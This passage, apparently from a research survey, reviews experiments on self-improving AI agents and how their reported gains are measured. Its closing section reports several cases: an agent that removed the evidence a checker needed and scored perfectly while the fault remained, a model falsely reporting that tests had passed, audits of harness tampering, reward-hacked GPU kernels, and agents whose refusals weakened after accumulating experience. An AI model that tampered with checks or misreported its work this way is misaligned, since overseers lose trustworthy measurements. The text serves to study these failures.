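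Yunjue Agent accumulates tools over a long stream of questions. Its workflow and prompts are fixed, and only the library changes. It has more predefined roles than the other systems in this section:

- the Manager chooses tools for a question and requests missing ones
- the Tool Developer writes them in Python
- the Executor uses them to answer the question
- the Integrator puts the answer into the required form
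- the Aggregator groups tools that do the same job
- the Merger turns each group into one tool

OpenAI's Codex writes the tools. In the main experiments, Gemini 3 Pro does the rest.

The Manager may request a new tool only if the existing ones can't do the job even in combination. The tool has to read or process something external, such as a file or a web page, or do complex calculations. It must also be as general as possible, so a weather tool should take a city name as input instead of working only for Beijing. The Executor can stop halfway through a question and ask for a tool that nobody foresaw. If a tool fails, the system uses the error message to revise it, and it discards tools that the Executor never used.

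The system handles 16 questions at a time, so several copies of the agent may invent the same tool. After each batch, the Aggregator compares the tools' names, descriptions and inputs. It may group two tools only if one function could do both jobs with the same method. For example, it may group two web search tools, but not a tool that uploads files with one that downloads them. The Merger then reads the code in each group and writes a single replacement. In Li and colleagues' published algorithm, the replacement enters the library without a test, so a merge could replace working tools with a faulty one.

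### How well the library worked

Li and colleagues tested the system on five benchmarks. Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) has 2,500 expert-level questions from many subjects. DeepSearchQA requires long web searches, and FinSearchComp requires financial data. The two xbench sets contain Chinese questions on science and web research. The system created its tools without guidance from the correct answers.

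Starting with an empty library, the agent scored 73.5% on DeepSearchQA and 65.0% on FinSearchComp. Gemini 3 Pro with web search and a Python interpreter scored 56.6% and 49.9%. The gap was much smaller on HLE, where the agent scored 48.0% and Gemini 45.8%. Gemini's scores on the two search benchmarks come from other publications, so differences in prompts and search tools may explain some of the gap on those two benchmarks.

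In a closer comparison using GPT-5 on 200 questions, the agent got between 47.5% and 51.5% right, depending on the batch size, while GPT-5 with only a Python interpreter got 40.0%. More than 99% of calls to the saved tools succeeded, compared with 82% of the programs that GPT-5 wrote from scratch. Failed programs and their error messages also filled up the conversation, which Li and colleagues think made the model's reasoning worse.

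This is better evidence for using well-made tools than for accumulating them. The two versions differ both in whether they keep tools and in who writes them, since Yunjue Agent has a specialist role for programming. Li and colleagues don't report a version that uses the same Tool Developer but discards its tools after each question, which would separate the two effects.

The tool library began empty, and the paper describes its most popular tools, which search the web, fetch text and evaluate mathematical expressions, as having emerged spontaneously. This is doubtful because the Manager's fixed, human-written prompt names `web_search`, `fetch_web_text` and `eval_math_expression` as examples of good tools. The prompt also requires both a search tool and a tool for reading pages whenever a task needs the internet.

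### From HLE to four other benchmarks

Li and colleagues also gave the agent the library built on HLE before it began the other benchmarks. The table compares this with starting from an empty library.

| Benchmark | Questions | Score, empty start | Score, HLE library | New tools, empty start | New tools, HLE library |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSearchQA | 900 | 73.5% | 74.6% | 34 | 23 |
| FinSearchComp | 391 | 65.0% | 65.4% | 18 | 8 |
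| xbench-ScienceQA | 100 | 76.5% | 80.2% | 13 | 0 |
| xbench-DeepSearch | 100 | 59.7% | 60.6% | 16 | 0 |

The tools work outside the benchmark that produced them, and on the two Chinese benchmarks the agent needed no new ones. But the scores barely changed. The largest gain, on xbench-ScienceQA, is fewer than four questions out of 100. An agent that starts without tools needs only 13 to 34 for one of these benchmarks, so it soon catches up. The library mainly saves the work of rebuilding the same tools.

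Two details weaken the comparison of tool counts. Li and colleagues plot the library's growth as one sequence, from HLE through DeepSearchQA and FinSearchComp to the two xbench sets. The agent may therefore have started the xbench sets with tools from all three earlier benchmarks, including one that tests similar web research. For DeepSearchQA starting from an empty library, one table gives 34 new tools and another gives 16 with the same model. If 16 is correct, the agent wrote more new tools with the HLE library than without it.

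The four benchmarks also differ more in subject than in the work they require. A financial question and a chemistry question can both require finding a page, reading it and doing a calculation. A web search tool helps on all four benchmarks, but it wouldn't help with a task such as teaching a robot to stand.

### When the library stops growing

The agent created 97 tools over the 2,500 HLE questions, most of them early on. Tool creation picked up again between about the 2,000th and 2,400th question, when the subject changed from mostly mathematics to social sciences and other fields. The agent created hardly any tools on the later benchmarks. Li and colleagues also froze the tool library at four points and tested each version without allowing new tools. Accuracy rose sharply between the version frozen 10% of the way through HLE and the one frozen at 40%, and only slightly after that.

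They propose a measure of this levelling off, which they call evolutionary generality loss:

$$EGL(t) = \frac{C_t}{U_t}$$

Here $C_t$ is the number of tools the agent has created by step $t$, and $U_t$ is the total number of times it has used any tool. With 40 tools and 1,000 uses, the loss is 0.04. If the library grows to 60 tools by the 10,000th use, the loss falls to 0.006. The loss falls whenever the agent creates fewer new tools per use than its average so far.

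Li and colleagues compare this ratio to the training loss of a neural network, but unlike a training loss, it does not measure mistakes. If the agent stops writing tools and keeps using the old ones, the ratio approaches zero even if every tool returns wrong answers. The ratio can show when a library has stopped growing, but the accuracy of the frozen versions is better evidence that the library had become good enough.

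A larger tool library doesn't necessarily lead to a higher score. On FinSearchComp, GPT-5 built 25 tools and scored 65.2%, while Gemini 3 Pro built 18 and scored 65.0%. On DeepSearchQA, GPT-5 mini built 47 tools but scored 42.5%, far below both larger models.

### MOSS: changing the program of a deployed assistant

A new tool can't fix a fault in the code that decides which tools to offer or where to send a message. In *MOSS*, Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe a system that rewrites this code in a deployed assistant. They applied it to OpenClaw, an open-source assistant that people use through services such as Slack and Discord.

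MOSS collects evidence in two ways. A scheduled scan looks through recent conversations for poor answers, and the assistant can flag a conversation when its user is dissatisfied. A model scores each passage, and the weak ones go into a batch for that conversation, with eight passages per batch by default. A command then starts the repair, which has seven stages:

1. Locate the likely cause of the failures.
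2. Plan a change.
3. Review the plan.
4. Write the code.
5. Review the code against the plan.
6. Score the new version's answers.
7. Decide whether to finish, continue or give up.

MOSS fixes the order of the stages and the rules for ending the loop. A separate coding agent, such as Claude Code or Codex, does the work at each stage, so OpenClaw doesn't edit itself the way a hyperagent does.

Before the scoring stage, MOSS starts temporary copies of the new version and runs each task in the batch on them several times. The copies have no access to the user's data or the live assistant. A model rates each answer on four to seven criteria that it chose before the first change, so the criteria can't shift to suit the new code. If several rounds bring no improvement, MOSS keeps the best version so far and marks the process as converged, which can mean either that the problem is solved or that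 progress has stopped.

The new version goes live only if the user approves it, and the user can first ask to see the plans, code changes and scores. MOSS then restarts the assistant with the new program and leaves the stored conversations, memories and passwords in place. For up to 90 seconds, it checks every five seconds whether the assistant is running and responding. This can detect a crash but not whether the assistant's advice has become worse. If three checks in a row succeed, the change is complete; otherwise, MOSS restores the last version known to work.

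### The test on four tasks

Cai and colleagues tested MOSS, using DeepSeek V3.2 as the model, on four tasks from Claw-Eval, which consist of two tasks in two languages each. In one, the assistant checks whether urgent support requests met their deadlines. In the other, it traces why automatic restocking has failed. Each score is the average of three attempts, and 0.75 counts as a pass.

| Task | Before | After one round |
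|---|---|---|
| Deadlines, Chinese | 0.33 | 0.53 |
| Deadlines, English | 0.25 | 0.55 |
| Restocking, Chinese | 0.22 | 0.46 |
| Restocking, English | 0.21 | 0.90 |
| Average | 0.25 | 0.61 |

The assistant had been looking up several items with a single shell command and then mixing up or losing parts of the result. MOSS added 177 lines of code in three files. The new code blocks these combined commands and adds a hint to the output when a command returns data on several items.

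All four scores rose, so the change probably helped with these tasks. Nearly half of the total gain comes from the English restocking task, and its Chinese version improved much less. Cai and colleagues tested only the four tasks that MOSS was meant to repair, so the experiment shows that the system can fix failures it has seen, but not whether the fix helps with similar requests or harms different ones. The researchers supplied the failures themselves and had the program approve the change automatically, so they didn't test the scan of real conversations or a user's judgement.

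### Do code edits last longer than prompts and memories?

Most deployed assistants that improve themselves change their prompts, memories or stored skills. Cai and colleagues argue that it is better to change the code. Code can do anything a prompt edit can, since a program may contain the prompt, and it can also repair faults that no prompt can fix. A code change takes effect every time, whereas an instruction works only if the model follows it. They add that instructions and memories pile up over weeks of use, and the model attends less to each one.

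An agent that can rewrite its source code can fix problems that changes to its instructions can't. If a program sends messages to the wrong channel, for example, better instructions to the model won't redirect them. But having more possible changes doesn't make the right one easier to find, and a mistake in code can do more damage than a mistake in instructions.

Lin and colleagues found that weak models often don't follow new instructions, which gives some support to the point about reliability. MOSS's own fix only partly avoids this problem. Its block on combined commands works whether or not the model follows instructions, but its added hint is text that the model has to read and follow. Reliability is a drawback when the rule is wrong, as with the compaction code that Luna wrote in Xu's experiments.

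The MOSS experiment provides no evidence on whether prompts and memories become less effective over time. It covered only one round of changes and four tasks. It did not let instructions accumulate over weeks or include a version that edited prompts instead of code. Such a version would have been easy to add, because a sentence in the prompt could have told the assistant to look up each item separately. A proper test would give the same failures to a system that edits prompts and one that edits code, run both for several weeks, and compare them on new requests.

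*Phronix* describes an agent that saves predictable steps as executable tools and judgements that depend on context as written skills. For example, it would use code to convert a currency, but follow written instructions to decide whether a customer's complaint needs a human.

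## Four experiments on whether gains survive new tasks

Cai and colleagues tested MOSS only on the four tasks it had to repair. Four other experiments from 2026 measure how much of a gain remains on new tasks. They cover research agents, mathematical proofs, terminal work and a mix of four domains, and some rule out considerably more alternative explanations than others.

### AIDE: benchmarks that played no part in selection

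AIDE is a research agent from Weco AI. It repeatedly rewrites a program to improve a measurable result, such as the accuracy of the model that a training script produces. In *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026) built a system that edits AIDE's code. They started from a pared-down version of AIDE and compared the results with the version Weco's engineers had developed over two years.

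That human-engineered version also proposed every edit in the main run. Each accepted rewrite became the code to edit next, but the editor stayed the same, as in ADAS, so the title's "recursive self-improvement" fits the main run only loosely.

The system graded each candidate rewrite on a fixed set of tasks in three areas: training machine-learning models, solving contest puzzles with heuristics, and improving other agents' scaffolds. During a task, the agent saw only a public score. The system graded it on private data and kept a rewrite only if its grade beat the best so far. About a quarter of the rejected rewrites had scored higher than the current version on the public data, so a rule based on public scores would have favoured them.

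In eight days, the system accepted seven of 99 proposals. The grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778, above the human-engineered agent's 0.749. Srikanth and colleagues then tested the versions from steps 47 and 85 on four benchmarks that had never affected selection. The table gives the average score and its standard error.

| Benchmark | Seed | Step 47 | Step 85 (final) | Human-engineered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
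| ALE-Bench: 10 contest optimisation problems | 1536 ± 33 | 1713 ± 26 | 1790 ± 9 | 1511 ± 35 |
| MLE-Bench: 22 machine-learning competitions | 0.678 ± 0.006 | 0.730 ± 0.005 | 0.722 ± 0.011 | 0.708 ± 0.007 |
| FML-Bench: 18 machine-learning research tasks | 15.0 ± 0.9 | 19.7 ± 1.2 | 19.9 ± 1.1 | 19.6 ± 1.0 |
| WeatherBench 2: one forecasting task | 0.262 ± 0.205 | 0.798 ± 0.003 | 0.793 ± 0.005 | 0.404 ± 0.193 |

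The final version beat the seed on all four benchmarks, and on the first three the gap was more than three times its standard error. It also clearly beat the human-engineered agent on ALE-Bench, although that agent did no better than the seed there. Its lead over the human-engineered agent on MLE-Bench was about one standard error, and the two were level on FML-Bench.

Weather forecasting is the only task from a domain that the selection tasks didn't cover. The agents had to improve the core of a physics-based forecasting model. Both evolved versions found the same kind of change to its numerical methods in all three attempts, while the seed and the human-engineered agent each found a comparable solution at most once. The evolved agents' greater reliability is good evidence of cross-domain transfer, but it comes from one task and three attempts per agent.

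Between steps 47 and 85, the system accepted two more rewrites with higher grades, but only the ALE-Bench score clearly rose. On the other three benchmarks, the versions from steps 47 and 85 scored within one standard error of each other, so the later grade increases corresponded to little improvement on most of the new tasks.

Some of the rise in the grade may also come from a patch to a scoring script. In one selection task, the script failed on every test case if any single case failed, and the evolved agent included a fix. Srikanth and colleagues call this a repair rather than an exploit, which seems fair, but it could still raise the grade without making the agent better at research. The external benchmarks use other scoring programs, so they don't have this problem.

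Most of the useful edits look familiar. The seed put its full history into every prompt, while the final version used a short summary. By the end of a run on ALE-Bench or FML-Bench, the final version's prompts were about 50 times shorter than the seed's. On three of the benchmarks, every agent had the same dollar budget per run, so shorter prompts left money for more attempts. The final version also spread its attempts over five strategies instead of always refining the best solution. A new rule meant to avoid solutions that scored well by luck never changed a choice in the held-out runs. Srikanth and colleagues say they don't know which components matter, and they report no component ablation like the one in the hyperagents experiment.

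They also ran the seed and the final version with two stronger models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5. The gain on ALE-Bench held with both. However, 48 of the seed's ALE-Bench runs ended early because the prompt exceeded the model's context window, so part of this gain again comes from the seed crashing. On MLE-Bench, the difference with Fable 5 was within one standard error.

A further test measured reward hacking. The agents wrote GPU kernels, small programs for graphics processors, and saw how fast each ran in isolation. A kernel counted as a hack if it looked faster in isolation but lost more than half of that speed-up, or crashed, when used to train a model. Out of 38 cases, 21 counted as hacks for the seed (55%), 12 for the final version (32%) and 15 for the human-engineered agent (39%). The fall from 21 to 12 is encouraging, but the difference of three between the final version and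 the human-engineered agent could easily be chance. The measure also counts kernels as hacks if they were written honestly but work only in isolation.

Srikanth and colleagues tested whether the evolved agent was also a better editor by having its step-47 version propose edits in three runs of 50 steps. Those runs ended at an average grade of 0.780, compared with 0.782 for three runs with the human-engineered editor. The researchers call the result inconclusive.

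The main weakness is that all the external results come from agents evolved in one run. Two other complete runs accepted only two and four rewrites, and Srikanth and colleagues don't report how the agents from those runs did on the external benchmarks.

### Lean proofs: a benchmark that grows harder with the agent

AIDE's selection tasks stayed the same throughout. *Self-Modifying Lean Proof Agents with Verifier-Grounded Benchmark Coevolution* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) changes the tasks as the agents improve. Its agents write proofs in Lean, a formal language with a checker that verifies every step. Whether a proof counts depends only on the checker, which the agent cannot change. The agent may rewrite its prompts, tools and procedure, as well as the code that makes the edits. The seed agent makes one attempt at each problem.

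The benchmark begins with 76 problems: 27 easy exercises, 46 competition problems from the miniF2F collection and three from the Putnam, a university competition. After each generation, if the best agent solves more than 30% of the benchmark, the system replaces up to six problems that every agent in that generation solved. The replacements come from the next level of difficulty if the best agent solves at least 70% of the current level, and otherwise from the current level. New problems count as unsolved, so each replacement lowers the percentage solved and slows later changes to the benchmark.

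Scores on different sets of problems aren't comparable, so the system runs the best agent again on the new set and adjusts a coefficient:

$$c_{t+1} = c_t \cdot \frac{r_t}{r_{t+1}}$$

Here $r_t$ and $r_{t+1}$ are that agent's scores on the old and new sets. If its score drops from 40% to 32%, the coefficient rises by a factor of 1.25, so 32% on the new set counts as much as 40% on the old one. The coefficient rose from 1 to 3.17 over 15 generations.

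Li and colleagues measured the real gain on 244 other miniF2F problems that never affected selection. The practice scores in the table are the agents' solve rates multiplied by the coefficient for their generation.

| Agent | Adjusted practice score | Held-out problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| Seed | 0.37 | 12.7% |
| Generation 2 | 0.69 | 38.9% |
| Generation 9 | 0.68 | 11.9% |
| Generation 13 | 0.92 | 40.6% |
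| Generation 15 | 0.96 | 45.1% |

The agents from generations 2 and 9 have almost the same practice score, but one solved 95 held-out problems and the other solved only 29, fewer than the seed. The adjusted score was a very poor guide to ability, and the system chose the weaker agent as the best of its generation.

A second run kept the original 76 problems for all 15 generations. Its two highest-scoring agents solved 32.0% and 26.6% of the held-out problems, compared with 45.1% for the best agent from the changing benchmark. Li and colleagues conclude that a benchmark that grows harder gives better guidance. They tested nine agents from the changing benchmark and only two from the fixed one, which favours the changing one. But picking the best of nine equally good agents would add only about five points on 244 problems, too little to explain the 13-point gap.

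The timing is a bigger problem for their conclusion. The generation 2 agent already beat both fixed-benchmark agents. By then the system had had at most two chances to change the benchmark, so at least 64 of the 76 problems were still the original ones. More than half of the final lead therefore appeared before harder problems could have had much influence. This early lead may have come from a few lucky edits, but one run of each kind is not enough to tell.

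The experiment also doesn't control for repeated attempts. The successful agents write a full proof, read Lean's error messages and try again, using tools to check that the theorems they cite exist. Li and colleagues report no results for an otherwise unchanged seed that gets several attempts. The 32-point gain on new problems is large, but adding a retry loop to the seed might produce much of it. Goedel-Architect, a hand-designed agent that uses a different model, solves 99.2% of the same test problems.

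### Terminal-Bench 2.0: a second round of optimisation

A deployed agent keeps encountering new kinds of tasks, so its owners will want to optimise it more than once. Wang, Kattakinda and Feizi (2026), in *Do Agent Optimizers Compound?*, tested whether a second round of optimisation builds on the first. They took 22 hard tasks from Terminal-Bench 2.0 and gave each of three optimisers 200 task attempts to improve the same GPT-5.5 agent on 12 of them. They then tested the improved agents on all 22 tasks, gave each optimiser another 200 attempts on the full set, and tested the agents again.

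GEPA has a model review records of earlier attempts, then rewrites only the prompt. Meta Harness has a coding agent edit the scaffold's code. RELAI-VCL, made by the company where Wang, Kattakinda and Feizi work, can edit both the prompt and the code. It rejects any change that makes the agent fail a task it could already do.

Each agent tried each task twice. The paper gives percentages for the 12 old tasks and for all 22, which the table shows as counts of successful trials. The counts for the 10 new tasks come from subtracting the old-task count from the total, which assumes that the old tasks weren't run again. The paper reports 65% for RELAI-VCL on the new tasks, which is consistent with this assumption.

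| Agent | Old tasks, after round one (of 24) | New tasks, after round one (of 20) | All tasks, after round two (of 44) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unoptimised | 15 | 10 | 25 |
| GEPA | 17 | 7 | 32 |
| Meta Harness | 16 | 14 | 26 |
| RELAI-VCL | 19 | 13 | 34 |

Wang and colleagues report negative transfer for GEPA's agent because it scored 54.5% on all 22 tasks, while the unoptimised agent scored 56.8%. The difference is one trial across all tasks and three trials on the new tasks alone, and either could easily be due to chance.

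GEPA's prompt is better evidence of overfitting. It grew from five lines to 103 in the first round and included lessons for three named practice tasks, with exact file paths and expected results. These lessons don't help on other tasks. The second round added two more such lessons and brought the prompt to 195 lines, so GEPA's recovery to 32 successes came at least partly from tasks whose answers were in its prompt.

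In the first round, Meta Harness made only general repairs, such as better detection of when a command has finished. Its agent did at least as well on the new tasks as RELAI-VCL's, although one of the paper's captions lists RELAI-VCL as the only method with positive transfer. In the second round, every change it tried made the agent worse. Meta Harness adopted one of these changes anyway, which reduced its total from 30 successes to 26.

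RELAI-VCL went from 32 successes to 34. Wang and colleagues attribute its results to the rule against breaking old tasks. This is plausible, but the optimisers also differ in what they can edit, and there is no version of RELAI-VCL without the rule to compare it with. RELAI-VCL's edits also make the agent look for the task's verifier, the program that checks the result. When the agent can read that program, a higher score may partly reflect knowing what the test checks.

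### EvoAgentBench: recording, delivering and using experience

A method can fail on new tasks because nothing in the old tasks was relevant to them. *EvoAgentBench* (Gao, Hu and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark that excludes this explanation. A model read records of attempts at more than 2,500 tasks and extracted reusable procedures, which the paper calls Abilities. In one task, the agent had to find every rotation of a long string that matches another string. It compared them one position at a time, which took too long. The Ability is to use a linear-time matching algorithm, and it includes a description of when this applies.

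Gao and colleagues then chose 528 training tasks and 267 test tasks so that every test task shares at least one Ability with a training task. The tasks come from four domains: web research, programming problems, software repair and office work. The agents ran in two scaffolds with three models each, for 24 combinations of scaffold, model and domain.

The three automatic methods change what the agent reads, not its control code. Memento stores past cases and retrieves similar ones. ReasoningBank stores general strategies and retrieves those that seem relevant. GEPA writes one prompt for all tasks. Anchor, a reference for comparison, uses skills extracted from the training tasks and selects them for each test task using the benchmark's labels. Real tasks don't have these labels, so Anchor can't be used on them.

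| Method | Qwen3.5-27B | Qwen3.5-397B | Gemma-4-31B | Combinations that got worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memento | −2.4 | +1.5 | −0.7 | 7 of 24 |
| ReasoningBank | +3.6 | +2.4 | +0.4 | 6 of 24 |
| GEPA | +1.2 | +3.5 | +5.7 | 4 of 24 |
| Anchor | +7.5 | +10.5 | +5.8 | 0 of 24 |

The first three columns give the average change in points. Gao and colleagues emphasise that every automatic method made some combinations worse, but most of the individual scores have a standard error of three to six points. If a method truly added three points to every combination and each measured difference had a standard error of six points, about seven of the 24 combinations would still appear to get worse.

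The extreme cases are better evidence of inconsistency. With the smaller Qwen model, Memento lowered the software repair score from 45.8% to 9.5% in one scaffold and raised it slightly in the other. GEPA raised the software repair score by 20 points with Gemma in one scaffold and lowered the office work score by 12 points with the smaller Qwen model in the other.

Gao and colleagues distinguish three points at which experience can be lost. In the string example, a method might record that the program was too slow but not how to make it faster (encoding). It might record the right algorithm but retrieve something else because the next task is worded differently (routing). Or the model might receive the right advice and ignore or misapply it (uptake).

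Anchor's results show that the training tasks contained useful procedures and that all three models could use them. This makes encoding and routing the more likely problems for the automatic methods, but the experiment can't separate their effects because Anchor has both better skills and better routing. The model that extracted Anchor's skills had also seen attempts by three other models and the correct answers to the training tasks. Delivering Anchor's skills through an ordinary search tool would show how much of its advantage comes from the labels.

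### Why the selection score is too high

Suppose 20 agents each have a 50% chance of solving any task, and all of them attempt the same 50 tasks. Their scores will differ by chance, with a standard deviation of about 7 points, and the best will score around 63% on average. A developer who started with an agent that scored 50% and then selected the best of the 20 would report a gain of about 13 points, but the selected agent would still score 50% on average on new tasks.

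The next table shows how many points the best agent gains by luck alone.

| Agents compared | 50 tasks | 200 tasks | 500 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 8 | 4 | 3 |
| 20 | 13 | 7 | 4 |
| 80 | 17 | 9 | 5 |

Luck raises the best agent's score somewhat less on real benchmarks, because they include tasks that every agent solves and tasks that no agent solves, and these add no noise. If half of the 50 tasks were like that, the best of 20 agents would gain about 9 points by luck instead of 13.

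Real agents also differ in ability, so the winner's lead is seldom all luck. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) gives a formula for the average amount by which the best of $K$ candidates overstates its gain:

$$(1 - h^2)\,\sigma\,\kappa_K + E[c]$$

Here $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the candidates' measured gains, and $h^2$ is the share of their variance that comes from real differences. $\kappa_K$ is the number of standard deviations by which the best of $K$ candidates is expected to exceed the average, about 1.87 when $K = 20$. The last term, $E[c]$, is the average error that all candidates share.

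In the example, $h^2$ is zero and the formula gives $7.1 \times 1.87 \approx 13$ points. If real differences were as large as the noise, $h^2$ would be 0.5 and $\sigma$ would be 10. The winner would then lead the average by about 19 points, and half of that lead would be real. Using fresh tasks in every round brings the shared error to zero on average, but it doesn't change the first term. A fair estimate requires testing the winner again on tasks that weren't used to choose it.

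The same paper shows how a loop can accept harmful edits. Suppose an edit lowers the true score by 2 points and the measurement error has a standard deviation of 2 points. The edit will appear to raise the score about 16% of the time, by an average of 1 point. AIDE's system accepts any rewrite with a higher grade. Srikanth and colleagues acknowledge that a single noisy comparison can therefore put a worse agent in charge of all later steps.

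The overstatement comes from memorisation as well as luck. GEPA's notes on the practice tasks can produce a real improvement on those tasks, which would appear each time the test was repeated. Running more trials removes the effect of luck but not memorisation, whereas testing on new tasks removes both.

### What each control excludes

| Control | Alternative explanation that it excludes |
|---|---|
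| Held-out split | The agent was lucky on the practice tasks or memorised them |
| External benchmark | The agent adapted to something that all tasks in one benchmark share, such as the answer format |
| Equal compute | The agent did better only because it spent more on each task |
| Repeated runs | A lucky search or a lucky measurement produced the result |
| Replaced model | The edits only corrected a poor fit between the seed and one model |

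All four experiments tested agents on held-out tasks. A held-out test is less informative when researchers use it to choose which agent to report, as they did in the Lean experiment.

Only the AIDE experiment used external benchmarks. The Lean agents practised on miniF2F problems and were tested on other miniF2F problems, and in EvoAgentBench each domain's training and test tasks come from one benchmark. Those two results support the narrower claim that gains carry over to new tasks from the same benchmark.

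Experiments can equalise compute during the search or during the test. Wang, Kattakinda and Feizi gave every optimiser the same number of search attempts, but this doesn't limit how much compute the finished agents use on a task. AIDE limits that with a budget in dollars. In EvoAgentBench, GEPA's best average gain was with Gemma, but the agents also took over 40% more turns per task in both scaffolds, so the extra turns may explain some of the gain.

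Srikanth and colleagues ran each agent ten times on every ALE-Bench problem, which measures each agent's performance precisely but doesn't show how much results would vary if the search for agents were repeated. Xu's intervals also leave out this variation. The Lean and Terminal-Bench experiments ran each search only once, so their comparisons between methods are the least secure.

Srikanth and colleagues included the seed as a baseline when they replaced the model. EvoAgentBench used three models, but the automatic methods learned afresh with each. This tests whether a method works with several models, but not whether what it learns with one carries over to another. Anchor does test whether learning carries over, because its skills came from other models' attempts.

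## What goes wrong when agents alter their own structure

A held-out test can show that an agent got better at its tasks, but not that it is still safe to use or that its edits did not interfere with the measurement. In experiments, self-modifying agents have defeated a check on their own behaviour, stopped refusing harmful requests as they gained experience, and reused unsafe procedures in later tasks. Agents may also come to change faster than people can review them, but this is still mostly a forecast.

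### A perfect score from a disabled check

Zhang and colleagues once gave the DGM the goal of fixing a fault in Claude 3.5 Sonnet instead of solving more tasks. In very long conversations, the model sometimes wrote out a tool call and its result as ordinary text without calling the tool. In one log, it wrote that six tests had passed when it hadn't run any of them.

The DGM ran for 150 iterations and scored each agent on three SWE-bench tasks. An agent earned one point on a task if its log contained no invented tool use, and then a second if the model used a real tool in every call. The score was the average over the three tasks, so the maximum was 2.0. The agent couldn't see the checking code while editing itself, but that code relied on traces that the agent's own program left in the log. The agent had instructions not to change those traces.

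Agent 96 scored 1.67. Its ancestors had improved the record of tool use and then tried several fixes, including deleting invented results from the model's text. Deleting them treats the symptom more than the cause, but Zhang and colleagues don't count it as cheating. Agent 114 scored 2.0 after only two edits. The second edit removed the evidence the check needed, so the check missed a fault that was still there.

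No one could have detected the hack from the score, which was perfect. Zhang and colleagues print the edit, which the archive had preserved, but they say only that they observed the hack, not how they found it. Someone had probably read the agent's code or its logs.

The edit doesn't look like deliberate sabotage, because a comment beside it describes a change of log format. The model may have been tidying up code it was supposed to leave alone. A system that selects by score would favour the edit either way.

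The agent couldn't edit the evaluator, but it could edit some of the evidence the evaluator used. A fixed evaluator can therefore protect a measurement only if the agent can't alter that evidence either. Agents hacked the score somewhat less often when they couldn't see the checking functions, though Zhang and colleagues don't give figures for this.

### How often an audit found tampering

In *Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents*, Wang, Zhang and Shao (2026) searched the published records of five systems for edits of this kind. They define tampering broadly, as any edit that breaks an obligation the scaffold should meet, such as storing results that match the real ones, including every required test, or keeping the agent within its permissions. An edit counts even if the model didn't mean to cheat and the score didn't go up.

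Real edits had no verified labels, so the researchers first built a test for auditors. They had a model insert pairs of edits into recorded changes. One edit in each pair was tampering, and the other was a harmless edit in the same place that seemed to serve the same purpose. An auditor therefore couldn't succeed by recognising the style of inserted code. GPT-5.6 Luna found 74.9% of the planted tampering and wrongly flagged 6.3% of the harmless edits. GPT-5.6 Sol found 86.7% and wrongly flagged 9.3%, but it cost about 30 times as much, so the researchers used Luna for the real records.

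The table shows the results. The numbers of iterations are approximate and follow from the reported totals.

| System | Iterations | Iterations with at least one finding | Findings per iteration |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADAS | 130 | 84.6% | 1.12 |
| Hyperagents | 450 | 73.6% | 0.94 |
| DGM | 140 | 63.1% | 1.18 |
| ScientistOne | 55 | 29.6% | 0.31 |
| AFlow | 115 | 18.3% | 0.18 |

AFlow searches for better workflows, which it represents as code. ScientistOne, an automated research system, edits its task files but not its own scaffold.

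These are a model's findings, not confirmed cases. An iteration can contain many edits, and each could trigger a false alarm. If the auditor has an independent 6.3% chance of wrongly flagging each harmless edit, it will report tampering in nearly half of clean iterations with ten edits. The real rate may be lower, because the harmless edits in the test were designed to resemble tampering, but Luna also missed a quarter of the planted cases. Wang and colleagues checked a sample of the real findings by hand, but the main text gives no error rate for it. The audit is good evidence that questionable edits are common, but the percentages are rough, and the ranking may partly reflect how much code each system changes per round.

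The auditor also labelled which part of the loop each edit affected, and it assigned 59% of the Hyperagents findings to evaluation. This label is less reliable, since Luna identified the right part for only 40% of the planted tampering. The official evaluator in that system is outside the agent's reach, so many of these edits probably affected measurements the agents had built for their own use, such as score trackers, rather than the scores in the paper.

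The findings often lasted. By the end of a run, the best hyperagents had inherited an average of 5.2 from their ancestors, and the best DGM agents 3.5. Some appeared in the first ten iterations and remained through runs of 80 to 100. Both systems choose parents mainly by task score, so selection doesn't penalize a questionable edit unless it lowers that score.

### Safety lost without an attack

An agent can also become less safe even when nothing is wrong with its score. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) calls this misevolution, defined as self-improvement that deviates in unintended ways and leads to undesirable or harmful results. The paper looks for it in four things an agent may change: its model, memory, tools and workflow.

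Changing the model means retraining it, which systems with a frozen model don't do. Shao and colleagues compared several models before and after they had trained on tasks they generated themselves. All of the models became less safe on benchmarks of harmful requests and risky situations. The researchers also tested two models every ten steps over 200 steps of training and found that safety declined gradually. A separate computer-use agent refused harmful instructions and avoided phishing sites before self-training, but did neither afterward.

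The memory experiment is more relevant to self-modifying scaffolds, because the model's weights stayed the same. SE-Agent, a coding agent running on Qwen3-Coder-480B, worked through SWE-bench Verified for three rounds and wrote down strategies from its attempts. The researchers then gave it requests for harmful code, with and without these notes.

| | Without the notes | With the notes |
|---|---|---|
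| Refused | 99.4% | 54.4% |
| Carried out the harmful request | 0.6% | 20.6% |

In the remaining quarter of cases with notes, the agent apparently neither refused nor succeeded. Advice on repairing software was enough to weaken its refusals, even though nobody had planted anything harmful in its memory. The 45-point drop is too large to dismiss, although the comparison covers only one model and doesn't show which notes were responsible.

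A second memory experiment used 40 invented cases from sales, customer service, medicine and finance. Each gave the model a history of past actions and the feedback on them, then a new request. In over 60% of cases, leading models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, copied whatever had earned good feedback even though it was bad for the user or the company. One medical assistant, whose history showed that reassurance pleased patients, suggested deep breathing to someone with a gunshot wound. The researchers wrote these histories themselves, so the figure measures how models respond to misleading experience, not how often they acquire it. Shao and colleagues saw similar results when they let a history build up through simulated conversations.

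The tool experiments followed Alita's approach of saving new tools for later use. Agents built on leading models created and reused tools with potential vulnerabilities in over 76% of cases. When they searched for outside tools, they failed to recognise and reject malicious ones nearly 93% of the time. A potential vulnerability may never cause harm, and the 76% figure doesn't by itself show that agents write worse tools than people do. In another of the paper's examples, an agent caused a privacy problem by reusing a tool from one domain in another, so carrying tools into a new domain can bring new risks as well as useful skills.

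Shao and colleagues used AFlow to rearrange the steps in an agent's workflow in response to feedback from its tasks, and they include this among the four changes that can reduce safety. All these experiments measure how agents behave and don't show that the agents acquired harmful goals.

### Do useful but dangerous tools persist?

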